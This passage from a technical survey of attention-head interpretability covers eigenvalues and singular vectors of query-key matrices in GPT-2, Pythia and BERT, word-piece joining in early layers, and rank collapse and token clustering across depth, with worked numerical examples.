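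It then grouped about 3,000 common English tokens into coherent clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for densely connected communities in a network. The tokens with the highest scores for "red" were mainly other colours, such as "green" and "blue", in various spellings, and did not include "Red" or "RED". Scores were highest for pairs of tokens whose vectors were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and lower when the vectors were identical. The symmetric part of the QK matrix alone reproduced this pattern, and the antisymmetric part had little effect.

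These clusters are perhaps the clearest word groups found in any eigenvalue study of attention. But they are categories of interchangeable words, like those in the correspondence analysis of Macron and Cicero, so "cat" and "dog" belong together in this head whether or not they ever occur in the same phrase.

The analysis also multiplied the negative eigenvalues by 1.1, 0 and −0.5 and recalculated the scores. As in the small example, self-scores rose as the factor fell, and the categories remained. The rise was certain in advance because, by the formula above, removing the negative eigenvalues can never lower a self-score in any head. The second result is more informative. But the test changed only the calculated scores, so it doesn't show what would happen to GPT-2's predictions.

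### Half of the nonzero eigenvalues are always negative

In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) checked 9,512 heads in 14 models, from Pythia-70M to Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters. In every head, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of the symmetric part S are negative. L1H5 has 64 positive and 64 negative ones. The analysis of L1H5 counted only the 64 with the largest absolute values. It reported that 33 of them are negative and suggested that this explains why the head avoids the current word.

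The balance is a consequence of the way that attention multiplies queries by keys. If q and k are a token's own query and key, its self-score is

q · k = ¼|q + k|² − ¼|q − k|²

In a head of width 64, this is a sum of 64 squares minus a sum of 64 squares. It has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues as long as no row of W_Q or W_K is a linear combination of the other rows of the two matrices. O'Desky proves the general result and notes that almost any choice of queries and keys satisfies the condition, provided the head is no wider than half the residual stream. A randomly initialised head also has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues.

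Negative eigenvalues are therefore necessary for what L1H5 does but don't distinguish it from other heads. Any explanation of its behavior must include their sizes and the directions of their eigenvectors. In L1H5, the features that separate "cat" from "dog" must lie largely along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, and the features they share largely along eigenvectors with positive ones.

Training does affect the sizes. O'Desky sorted the heads by whether the positive or the negative eigenvalues are larger overall, treating close cases as balanced:

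| Model | Positive larger | Balanced | Negative larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| OPT-13B | 75.7% | 6.0% | 18.3% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
| All 14 models | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

Heads in the last column might avoid the current word more often than the others, and comparing the heads' attention on real text would be an easy way to test this. O'Desky cautions that a head's category is not enough to determine what it computes.

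### How training makes the QK matrix symmetric

The symmetric part also tends to be larger than chance would predict. In a random QK matrix, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts each account for about half of the sum of squared entries. O'Desky found that the symmetric part exceeds this share in 76% to 99% of heads, depending on the model. All 14 models are GPT-style, so even models that process text in one direction learn partly mutual links.

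In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) compared how symmetric the QK matrices are in each layer of many models, including BERT, ModernBERT, GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral. The matrices were consistently more symmetric in models trained to fill in hidden words, such as BERT, than in models trained to predict the next word, such as GPT.

When token j helps to predict token i during training, the update to the QK matrix contains a term βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ, where βᵢⱼ measures token j's contribution to the prediction error. A BERT-style model also uses i to predict j, which adds βⱼᵢ xⱼxᵢᵀ. If βᵢⱼ and βⱼᵢ are similar, the sum is nearly symmetric. A GPT-style model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so the second term is missing. Saponati and colleagues show that a few columns of its QK matrix should then grow much larger than the rest, and they observed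 this. The attention score therefore depends disproportionately on a few coordinates of the attended token's vector.

When Saponati and colleagues initialized BERT-style models with symmetric QK matrices, the models learned faster and did better on language tasks. This is good evidence that the symmetry is useful and not just a by-product of training. Results about mutual word relations in BERT may therefore hold less strongly in GPT-style models, where direction matters more.

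### From weights to real texts

A rule calculated from the weights applies to real text only if the head receives the vectors that the calculation assumes. Layer normalisation changes these vectors before each attention layer. It subtracts the average of a token vector's entries, divides by their spread, and multiplies each entry by a trained factor. Elhage and colleagues show how to absorb everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The division rescales each token's vector by a positive number, so it can't turn copying into suppression, but it changes the effect's strength. In the query-key calculation, it can also change which of two words gets the higher score, because each word has its own divisor.

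Position causes a larger problem because rotary embeddings, which most current models use, give a head a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. If one word's query and another's key point the same way in one rotating pair of coordinates, that pair raises their score at distance 0 but lowers it at a distance where the rotation reaches 180 degrees. For the rotary models, O'Desky reports eigenvalues at distance 0, where a token attends to itself. These eigenvalues describe self-scores well, but a head that avoids the current word might still attend to an earlier copy of it. L1H5 does not have this problem because GPT-2 has no rotary embeddings and the head hardly uses position.

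Feed-forward layers change the vectors too. The analyses of L1H5 and the antonym heads both had to use vectors from after the first feed-forward layer instead of the original embeddings. This is a small correction for a head in layer 1, but the antonym head in Pythia-1B is in layer 9, and the calculation leaves out everything the layers in between add. In deeper layers, the vector for "bank" may already contain information about rivers or money, and no list of vocabulary tokens has separate entries for the two meanings.

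One way around this is to replace the vocabulary with features, which are recurring directions in the residual stream that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder learns to identify. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* uses them to study layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B from the weights alone. The resulting links between features were often somewhat meaningful, and those from OV matrices were generally easier to interpret than those from QK matrices. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, also explain attention through pairs of features, but they do so for particular texts, so their method lacks the main advantage of using weights alone.

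A single head may also be the wrong unit to analyze. Induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer, and their own QK matrices are hard to interpret without it. The best antonym scores in the largest GPT-2 and Pythia models were lower than in the next smaller ones, possibly because the relation is spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe preliminary work on attention superposition, in which a model spreads its attention features over several heads. The eigenvalues of one head would then mix parts of several relations.

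In many newer models, several query heads share one set of keys. We can still form a QK matrix for each query head, as *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) does for models that combine images and text. The paper removes the strongest singular components from these matrices by changing only the query weights. It also uses the symmetric and antisymmetric parts to examine whether hallucinations come from mutual or directional attention.

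The calculations are therefore practical for large models, as the results for Mistral Small also show. The evidence that connects eigenvalues to particular words is older and comes from smaller models: attention-only models with one or two layers, GPT-2 small, and models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Repeating the antonym test on a larger model would need little more than the same 54 word pairs, vectors from the layer just before each head, and a comparison with random heads from the same layer.

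## Singular vectors of the query-key matrix and the features they match

An eigenvector of the QK matrix applies the same direction to both tokens of a pair. This suits a head such as L1H5, which links "cat" to "dog" and "dog" to "cat" for the same reason. But many links join two different kinds of word. When pronouns attend to names, for example, one direction has to match the pronouns and another the names. The singular value decomposition gives such pairs of directions, so many researchers prefer it to eigenvalues for this matrix.

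Such a link may not show up in the eigenvalues. Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, the first for pronouns and the second for names, and the QK matrix has the rows (0, 5) and (0, 0). A pronoun query (1, 0) then has a score of 5 with a name key (0, 1), yet both eigenvalues are 0. The symmetric part has eigenvalues 2.5 and −2.5, but its eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), mix pronouns with names. The singular value decomposition gives one nonzero component, with singular value 5, query direction (1, 0) and key direction (0, 1).

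The OV matrix also has paired directions, but they play different roles. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image and text model CLIP, describes one direction in each pair as the one a head reads from the residual stream and the other as the one it writes to.

### An attention score as a sum

Let uₖ be the query directions of a head, vₖ the key directions and σₖ the singular values. Leaving out the constant factor √d, the attention score is

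sᵢⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

A head of width 64 has at most 64 terms in this sum. Each term pairs one query direction with one key direction, and it is large only if the attending token matches the query direction and the attended token matches the key direction. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the two directions to a key and a lock in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*.

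For example, suppose that a head has two components. The first matches pronouns with names and has a singular value of 0.5. The second compares gender and has a singular value of 2. The word "she" has the value 2 along the first query direction and 1 along the second. Its scores with three earlier words are:

| Attended word | Values along the two key directions | First component | Second component | Score |
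|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | 3 and 1 | 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 5 |
| "Tom" | 3 and −1 | 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2 | 1 |
| "slept" | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only words available, "she" gives "Anna" about 98% of its attention. Removing the second component would leave "Anna" and "Tom" with 49% each. The first component contributes more to the score of "Anna" than the second does, but it adds the same amount to the score of "Tom", so it doesn't favor either name over the other.

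The word "he" might have the values 2 and −1. Its score with "Tom" is then 5, because the product of the two negative values is positive. One component can therefore hold two rules, one for each sign. Reversing the signs of both uₖ and vₖ doesn't change the score, so it doesn't matter which gender is positive.

Llama 3.2-1B shows this kind of selectivity. Cho and colleagues put a name before a pronoun, saved the pronoun's vector, and inserted it into other prompts to see how much the model's answers changed. Information passed more strongly between matching pairs, such as "Newton" and "he", than between mismatched pairs, such as "Newton" and "she".

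### Labelling the directions

A 2022 analysis of GPT-2 medium popularised singular vectors as a way to read a model's weights. It decomposed the OV matrices and the feed-forward weights, then converted each singular vector into scores for the words in the vocabulary. In one late head, the highest-scoring words for the second vector were about writing, those for the third and fourth were about recordings, and those for the seventh were about social media. The highest-scoring words for the first vector were often all very common. Roughly 70% to 80% of the 50 strongest vectors in later layers were judged interpretable.

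The same approach never worked for QK matrices, possibly because attention often depends on grammar or position, and a direction that represents "second noun in the sentence" corresponds to no natural list of vocabulary words.

A reader of the analysis raised the more general objection that singular vectors with equal or nearly equal singular values have the same ambiguity as Laplacian eigenvectors with repeated eigenvalues. If both singular values in the pronoun example were 2, the query directions (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, with matching key directions, would be just as valid because they would give the same attention scores. The new pairs would look like a rule for women and a rule for men, whereas the original pairs looked like a rule for names and a rule for gender.

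Singular vectors are unstable when the gaps between their singular values are very small. In the OV matrices analysed, the singular values fell roughly exponentially, without such small gaps. This is reasonable evidence that the vectors are stable in those heads, but anyone who labels a singular vector in another model needs to check the gaps there too. A harder limit to avoid is that if a head uses more features than it has components, some features can't have a component to themselves.

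### Sparse attention decomposition

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, start from a particular attention score instead of a list of words. They look for the components of the head that produced it and expect only a few to matter.

Franco and Crovella tested this on GPT-2 small with 256 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier research had found attention heads that help with this task, including some that find the repeated name and others that move the correct name to the end of the prompt. They examined cases in which a head gives more than half of a token's attention to one earlier token, leaving out attention to the first token.

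One method separates useful components from noise by discarding the largest possible set of contributions that adds up to zero or less. Suppose the contributions to a score of 15 are 9, 6, 3, 2, −1, −1 and −3. The last five sum to zero, so the method discards them and keeps 9 and 6. In GPT-2 small, it typically kept 20 or fewer of the 64 components, and often only two or three.

The number depended on what the head does:

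| Head | Role | Components used |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | Attends to the previous token | Mainly one |
| L8H6 | Helps later heads to avoid the repeated name | About six, used consistently |
| L9H9 | Moves the correct name to the end | A larger set, with some frequent members |
| L3H0 | Finds an earlier copy of the same token | A broad set |

This pattern makes sense because a single positional feature can be enough to identify the previous token, while checking that two tokens are identical requires comparing them along many directions. Franco and Crovella also found small sets on ordinary text from The Pile, a large public collection, so the result is not specific to sentences about Mary and John.

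However, the rule can produce small sets even from noise. If 64 contributions were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their sum would typically be about 8 in size. When the sum is 8, the largest four or five contributions are usually enough to reach it. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the head detects only a few features. It is better evidence if the head consistently uses the same components across prompts, and interventions provide better evidence still.

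For the interventions, Franco and Crovella looked for earlier heads that write along the same directions as the components a later head used. They removed that part of an earlier head's output, or added it a second time. With some exceptions, removing it reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and adding it increased the preference. The changes to the vectors were tiny. When they changed only the later head's input, the cosine similarity between the old and new token vectors was generally above 0.999.

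*Talking Heads* (2024) provides related evidence for what such a signal contains. It controlled which name the later head avoided by replacing the output of certain heads with a scaled singular vector. Random heads and other components didn't have this effect. The signal controlled the relative position of the name to avoid, whatever the name was, so it wouldn't show up in a list of vocabulary words.

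Franco and Crovella mapped the heads involved by following such signals back through the layers. When limited to its most frequent links, the map had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69 against the heads from earlier research. The additional heads of grammatical interest include L2H8, which attends to the verb, such as "gave", and passes information to L4H11 and L8H6. The map leaves out the feed-forward layers, so it can't be a complete account of how GPT-2 finds the indirect object.

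### Why singular vectors might match features

There is no obvious reason for a singular vector to match a feature of the residual stream. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so several of them can match features closely only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied this in a toy model where they could observe the features directly.

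The basic model has 20 features but only 10 coordinates. Each token is the sum of a random set of features with random strengths. The model learns to recover the features from the sum, and an attention head learns to attend when one chosen feature is in the attending token and another is in the attended token. Without the head, the features settle into ten pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. Adding the head makes the two chosen features perpendicular to all the others and lines them up with the query and key directions of the only large singular value.

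A larger version has 100 features, 50 coordinates and 20 pairs of features that are relevant to the head. All 40 features in these pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the most important pairs had the largest singular values. In a smaller run with four pairs, the pairs lined up in order of importance during training, the first by about step 1,500 and the next by about step 4,000.

Franco and colleagues also prove a result for the case where the features are fixed and one pair matters. If x₁ is the relevant feature of the attending token and y₁ that of the attended token, the trained QK matrix has a single component with

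u₁ ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x₁ and v₁ ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y₁

Here Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all features that can occur in the attending token, and Σ_Y is the same sum for the attended token. If the features are spread equally in all directions, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact.

Otherwise the singular vector differs from the feature. For example, suppose an attending token has two possible features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and only x₁ matters. The formula gives a query direction of (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees away from x₁ but perpendicular to x₂, so the head can respond to x₁ without responding to x₂. A singular vector is therefore better understood as a detector for a feature than as the feature itself. Multiplying it by Σ_X recovers the direction of x₁, and this correction improved the match in the toy model too.

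The target attention in the proof comes from a matrix that already has these singular vectors. The proof shows that training recovers this matrix, but not that a head trained on language would learn a similar one. A second theorem allows approximate alignment if the features interfere only slightly. A third shows that a penalty on interference pushes a second pair of features to be perpendicular to the first.

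In the toy model, features aligned with singular vectors under looser conditions than the theorems require. When Franco and colleagues made the model's features as uneven as those a sparse autoencoder finds in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Alignment also persisted when the model used rotary embeddings. When the head had to detect more features than it had dimensions, some features shared directions, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

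The toy model couldn't learn the relevant pairs when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs were too uncommon. Most word meanings are much rarer than that in ordinary text. Language models train on far more data, so this threshold doesn't apply to them directly, but the toy results are more convincing for common grammatical features than for a feature such as "Halloween".

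### Evidence from Pythia and GPT-2

Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features that match singular vectors, a few components should account for the attention.

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they decomposed the attended token's score minus the average score of the other available tokens. In the pronoun example, this relative score for "Anna" is 5 − (1 + 0)/2 = 4.5. The name component contributes 1.5 and the gender component 3, which reflects their roles better than the original contributions of 3 and 2.

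To measure how concentrated the contributions c₁, c₂, … are, they used

S = (average of |cₖ|)² / (average of cₖ²)

S is 1 if all contributions have the same size and 1/64, or about 0.016, if only one of 64 is nonzero. In Pythia-160M, the average S of the heads involved in the indirect-object task fell during training. One to four components were then typically enough to account for the relative score, although some heads used many more.

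Franco and colleagues also rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values the same, and the fall in S disappeared. This control, which a simple count of components lacks, shows that the concentration depends on the particular directions of the singular vectors and doesn't come from a few large singular values. It doesn't directly prove that the vectors align with meaningful features. The researchers acknowledge that some vectors might instead match directions common to many features.

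### Random matrices and small singular values

Another way to look for learned structure is to compare the weights with random numbers. If a large matrix has m rows, n columns (with m no larger than n) and independent random entries with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its singular values lie between

s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n (1 + √(m/n))

Within this range they follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. For a square matrix the range starts at 0, so only unusually large values can fall outside it. For a matrix with a quarter as many rows as columns, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 times s√n, so values can also fall below it.

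Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) applied this baseline to BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B in *Small Singular Values Matter*. The query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the range expected of a random matrix, while those of the attention output matrices mostly stayed close to it. The singular vectors of the outliers tended to match the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary, and the vectors inside the random range matched them much less. Training therefore seems to have shaped the outliers most strongly.

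Staats and colleagues found similar results in Pythia when they removed one tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage decreased steadily towards the smallest values. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing values from the middle. In BERT, removing the small values before extra training on a specific task hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply.

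These tests used the query and key matrices separately. The QK matrix is their product, and the singular values of a product of two random matrices follow a different curve from those of a single random matrix. A fair baseline for one head would therefore be the product of random query and key matrices of the same sizes, or the head's weights from before training.

A component of the QK matrix with a small singular value can also matter for a simpler reason: its contribution to a score is σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ), so large projections can make up for a small σₖ. In the pronoun example, the component with the smaller singular value contributed more to the score of "Anna". In Pythia-160M, the largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values. Keeping only the few components with the largest singular values could therefore remove the ones that make one word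 attend to another.

### From components to words

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) turns the decomposition into a tracing method called ACC++. The method pairs each singular direction with each earlier part of the model that could have written along it. It then removes the pairs with the most influence on an attention weight until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed pairs are the signals. ACC++ accounts for rotary embeddings by rotating the token vectors first, so each head still needs only one QK matrix.

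On three tasks, most signals used a single singular direction. A language model described each signal based on texts where the signal was strong, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals for the indirect-object task were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

One of these descriptions, "second item in a parallel pair", is close to a grammatical one. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads of GPT-2 small write the signal it describes into the vector for "Kelly". Another head writes it into the vector for "to", and L9H9 then links the two words. When the correct name comes first, L9H9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. The same head can therefore make the same kind of link from different signals, which an attention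 map alone would not reveal.

Components can also capture associations between meanings. In Llama 3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues found a head, L11H25, that links "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". The automatic description of its second query direction was about festivals, and the description of the matching key direction was about months, holidays and seasonal events. Setting the singular value for this pair of directions to zero weakened the link. The head's first component had an unrelated description about places, so a single label for the whole head would be misleading.

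The intervention is more convincing than the labels. Cho and colleagues warn that automatic descriptions can score well even for random features, and that a singular vector may not have a single meaning. They also labelled only the three strongest components of each head, so they may have missed weaker ones that matter for particular words.

Even a correctly labelled component does not show which words form a phrase. Suppose a component makes nouns attend to adjectives in "old men sleep late young dogs run fast". If "men" and "dogs" both have the value 2 along its query direction, "old" and "young" both have the value 3 along its key direction, and the singular value is 1, then "dogs" has a score of 6 with both "old" and "young". Matching each noun to its own adjective requires another component that uses position, or token vectors that already contain information about their own phrase.

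Singular vectors could still help explain groups found by other methods. A researcher could take phrases that linguists have marked, or clusters from the graph Laplacian, and check which components produce the links inside them. If the same component linked words within noun phrases across many sentences, but rarely linked equally distant words in different phrases, this would be good evidence that the head responds to phrase structure.

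## How the structure changes from layer to layer

There is good evidence that the first layers of a Transformer join word pieces into words. Evidence that the middle layers then join words into phrases, and the last layers join phrases into sentences, is much weaker. If all three steps happened in this order, any method that groups tokens should find larger groups in deeper layers.

### Joining word pieces in the first layer

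GPT-2 splits many words into tokens that mean little on their own, such as "sap" and "iens" for "sapiens". Putting these pieces back together is called detokenization. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for it in the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, using only the model's weights (*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025).

The first layer is the easiest to analyse because its input is so simple. Token i enters as the sum of a vector eᵢ for the token and a vector pᵢ for its position. Layer normalisation divides this sum by σᵢ, the spread of its entries. Leaving out the constant factor √d, the attention score is

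sᵢⱼ = (eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (eⱼ + pⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + b · (eⱼ + pⱼ) / σⱼ

where b comes from a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One of them, eᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ), compares the two tokens and ignores their positions, apart from a small effect through σ.

Kamoda and colleagues fixed the second piece of a word or name as the attending token and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by this term. In head 7, "sap" ranks first for "iens" and "Al" ranks second, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". "Tok" ranks first for "yo", "North" for "Korea" and "Albert" for "Einstein". The first layer therefore links the parts of some names as well as the pieces of single words.

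They tested this across the vocabulary by checking whether the term is higher for tokens that often come just before the attending token in a large collection of web pages. The average AUROC was 0.88 for head 7, 0.81 for head 11 and 0.79 for head 6, but only 0.40 for head 1 and 0.29 for head 5. Head 1 mostly links a token to copies of itself, which doesn't help to complete a word. The test counts all frequent pairs, including ones like "of the", so a high AUROC means that the term tends to be higher for common neighbours. The examples are better evidence that some of these neighbours form words and names.

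A link between "sap" and "iens" is useful only if the two tokens are next to each other. Two of the six terms depend only on position. One rises almost steadily towards the current token and the other rises and falls in waves. Together they give nearby tokens more weight. For head 7, the attention weights calculated from these two terms closely match its average attention on real text. So the same head weights tokens by both how well they pair with the current token and how close they are to it.

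The formula also explains how the first token becomes an attention sink. Its position vector has an unusually large spread, so its σ is large. For example, if every earlier token has a score of −4 before division by σⱼ, and σⱼ is 5 for the first token and 1 for the others, the scores become −0.8 and −4. The first token then receives about 25 times as much attention as any other. In longer texts, the preference for nearby tokens can outweigh this effect.

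The study covers one layer of one small model. Most current models use rotary embeddings instead of position vectors, and many have no constant vector b, so the six terms don't apply to them directly. Attention only combines the pieces of a word, and later computation still has to turn the combination into the word's meaning. Because of the causal mask, "iens" can receive information from "sap" but not the other way round. Kamoda and colleagues don't explain how GPT-2 avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

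### Similar outputs in BERT

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, followed BERT through all its layers, using texts of 128 tokens. They compared the outputs of each head instead of its attention weights. If H is the table of a head's output vectors, with one row per token, their similarity matrix is

S = HHᵀ

Entry (i, j) of S is the dot product of the outputs for tokens i and j. S is symmetric, so it would suit eigenvalue analysis well. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of H, and at most 64 of the 128 can be nonzero because each output has 64 numbers. Halevi and colleagues set the diagonal of S to zero and studied the largest remaining entries, but did not decompose the matrix.

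In layer 1, counting from 0, tokens with similar outputs can be almost any distance apart. In layer 6, nearly all of them are very close together. In layer 11, the last, they are slightly farther apart and tend to be in the same sentence. Attention is scattered in the early layers, where its most common target is the marker at the start of the text. It concentrates near the diagonal of the attention map in the middle layers and on full stops and commas in the last ones.

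This looks like a progression towards sentences, but the evidence for the last stage is weak. Halevi and colleagues say that each text has about three or four sentences, so a same-sentence rate above 33% must come from learning. That is the right baseline only if the pairs are equally likely to be any distance apart. Nearby tokens are usually in the same sentence whatever the model has learned. For k sentences of equal length, the share of pairs at distance d that fall within one sentence is

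(128 − kd) / (128 − d)

as long as d is no longer than a sentence. The last column below applies the same count to the example text printed in the study, which has sentences of 24, 50, 20 and 29 tokens and a fragment of three:

| Distance between the tokens | Three equal sentences | Four equal sentences | The study's example text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 33% | 24% | 27% |
| 5 | 92% | 88% | 85% |
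| 10 | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| 20 | 63% | 44% | 41% |
| 30 | 39% | 8% | 21% |

A head that linked random pairs of tokens ten positions apart would have a same-sentence rate of 72% to 83%. In a text of three equally long sentences, any fixed distance below 32 tokens would give a rate above 33%. The published threshold is no higher than chance once short distances are taken into account. A fairer test would move each similar pair to a random place in the text, keeping the same distance between its tokens, and count how often the moved pair falls within one sentence.

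Punctuation could also explain the similarity within sentences, as it could the clusters in attention graphs. If the words in a sentence attend mostly to its full stop, their outputs consist mostly of the same value vector, so they are similar whatever the words mean. The focus on punctuation and the similarity within sentences could therefore be a single finding.

The dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths, not just their directions. Vectors of length 5 and 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have a dot product of 2.5, which is higher than the dot product of 1 for two vectors of length 1 that point the same way. In the last layer, most of a head's strongest pairs in a text share one particular token. A single long output vector would produce this pattern. Dividing each vector by its length before computing S would show how many of these pairs depend on vector length.

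### Why repeated attention makes tokens alike

Repeated averaging alone may make token vectors more similar with depth, regardless of the sentence. Each row of an attention map gives the weights for an average of the token vectors, so applying attention repeatedly shrinks the differences between them. In the two-token example at the beginning, each pass cut the difference between the tokens to 40% of its previous size.

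Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that differences can vanish much faster than this. Let R be the table of token vectors after subtracting the single vector that fits them all best, so that the size of R measures how much the tokens still differ. For a layer with one unmasked head and nothing else,

‖R′‖ ≤ c ‖R‖³

where R′ is the table after the layer and c depends on the weights. The cube arises because the differences enter three times. A score multiplies a query by a key, so the rows of the attention map differ by an amount that depends on two of these differences multiplied together. The head then uses those rows to average the tokens, which brings in the differences a third time. With c = 1 and a starting size of 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three.

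This result is called rank collapse, because a table whose rows are all identical has rank 1. The bound guarantees collapse only if c‖R‖² starts below 1, but Dong and colleagues observed it over a much wider range. They removed the residual connections from BERT, XLNet and ALBERT (a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer), so that each layer's output was no longer added to the residual stream. On 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, the token vectors in all three models rapidly became almost identical.

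### What the rest of the model changes

The two-token example shows how residual connections change the outcome. Suppose that every layer uses the same map and that the OV matrix multiplies every vector by a fixed factor. The last column gives the size of the difference relative to the common part after 12 layers, if both start at 1:

| Layer | Common part multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Relative difference after 12 layers |
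|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, factor 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.00002 |
| Residual connection, factor 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| Residual connection, factor 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Residual connection, factor −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 281 |

With a positive factor, the residual connection slows the collapse but doesn't stop it, and a small factor delays it longer. With a negative factor, which corresponds to negative OV eigenvalues, the layer removes part of what the tokens share, so they become less alike. Whether tokens become more alike with depth therefore depends on the trained weights as well as on attention's averaging.

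Dong and colleagues prove that infinitely many settings of the weights keep a network with residual connections from ever collapsing, but not that a typical trained model has one of these settings. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a preprint in which residual connections prevent collapse only when the weights are also large.

The feed-forward (MLP) layers can stretch small differences between tokens. In the theory, the more they can stretch these differences, the slower the guaranteed collapse. They did not seem to slow the collapse when Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from trained models, but that change gives the layers inputs unlike any in their training.

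Whether layer normalisation affects the collapse is disputed. Dong and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because they treat its rescaling as part of the head's weights, and multiplying the table of token vectors by a weight matrix cannot raise the table's rank. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) reports that later work refuted this by showing that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from 1 to the maximum. For some types of value matrix, however, the tokens collapse even with layer normalisation. The later work also proved that restricting attention to nearby tokens slows the collapse.

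Residual connections also let information bypass most layers, whereas building phrases from words and sentences from phrases would require several attention layers in sequence. Dong and colleagues trained small models to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, and then isolated the routes information could take. Routes through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.80, 0.60 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing. The tasks were artificial, and the models had at most three heads per layer. Induction heads show that language models do combine layers, but the result is a reason not to assume that each layer builds on the units of the one before.

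### Clusters on the way to collapse

Tokens can come together in stages. In an idealised model, each token is a point on a sphere and attention pulls it towards the tokens it already resembles. When attention is sharply focused, the points quickly form several clusters, which then merge slowly, one pair at a time. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, analyse how such clusters emerge and persist. *Clustering in causal attention masking* (2024) proves that tokens under a causal mask eventually form a single cluster, but reports that in simulations they usually form several clusters and stay that way for a very long time.

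In the simplest version of the theory, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so the clusters reflect only how similar the token vectors were at the start. This sequence of mergers therefore need not correspond to words, phrases and sentences.

Two informal forum posts from 2026, both containing some machine-generated text, looked for these clusters in trained models. *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, whose attention graphs were discussed earlier, also measured the token vectors of ALBERT, BERT and four sizes of GPT-2. The texts ranged from about 23 to 500 tokens and included a Wikipedia article, a letter from 1861, computer code and mathematical notation. The post calls many of its numbers provisional.

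One measure was the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Another was the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the token vectors use. If pₖ is the share of the kth singular value in the sum of all singular values, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Effective rank is 1 if a matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and 2 if it has exactly two and they are equal. The post also used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance and can leave tokens unassigned.

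ALBERT-base collapsed, with nearly all pairs passing the 0.9 threshold and the effective rank falling to about 1.4. But the post ran the model to 48 layers or beyond, and it was trained with only 12. In the later post, its effective rank began to fall only around the twelfth layer and it collapsed at about the twentieth, so the collapse is not part of the model's normal operation. The larger ALBERT-xlarge kept an effective rank above 55 after 48 layers, with less than 30% of pairs above the threshold.

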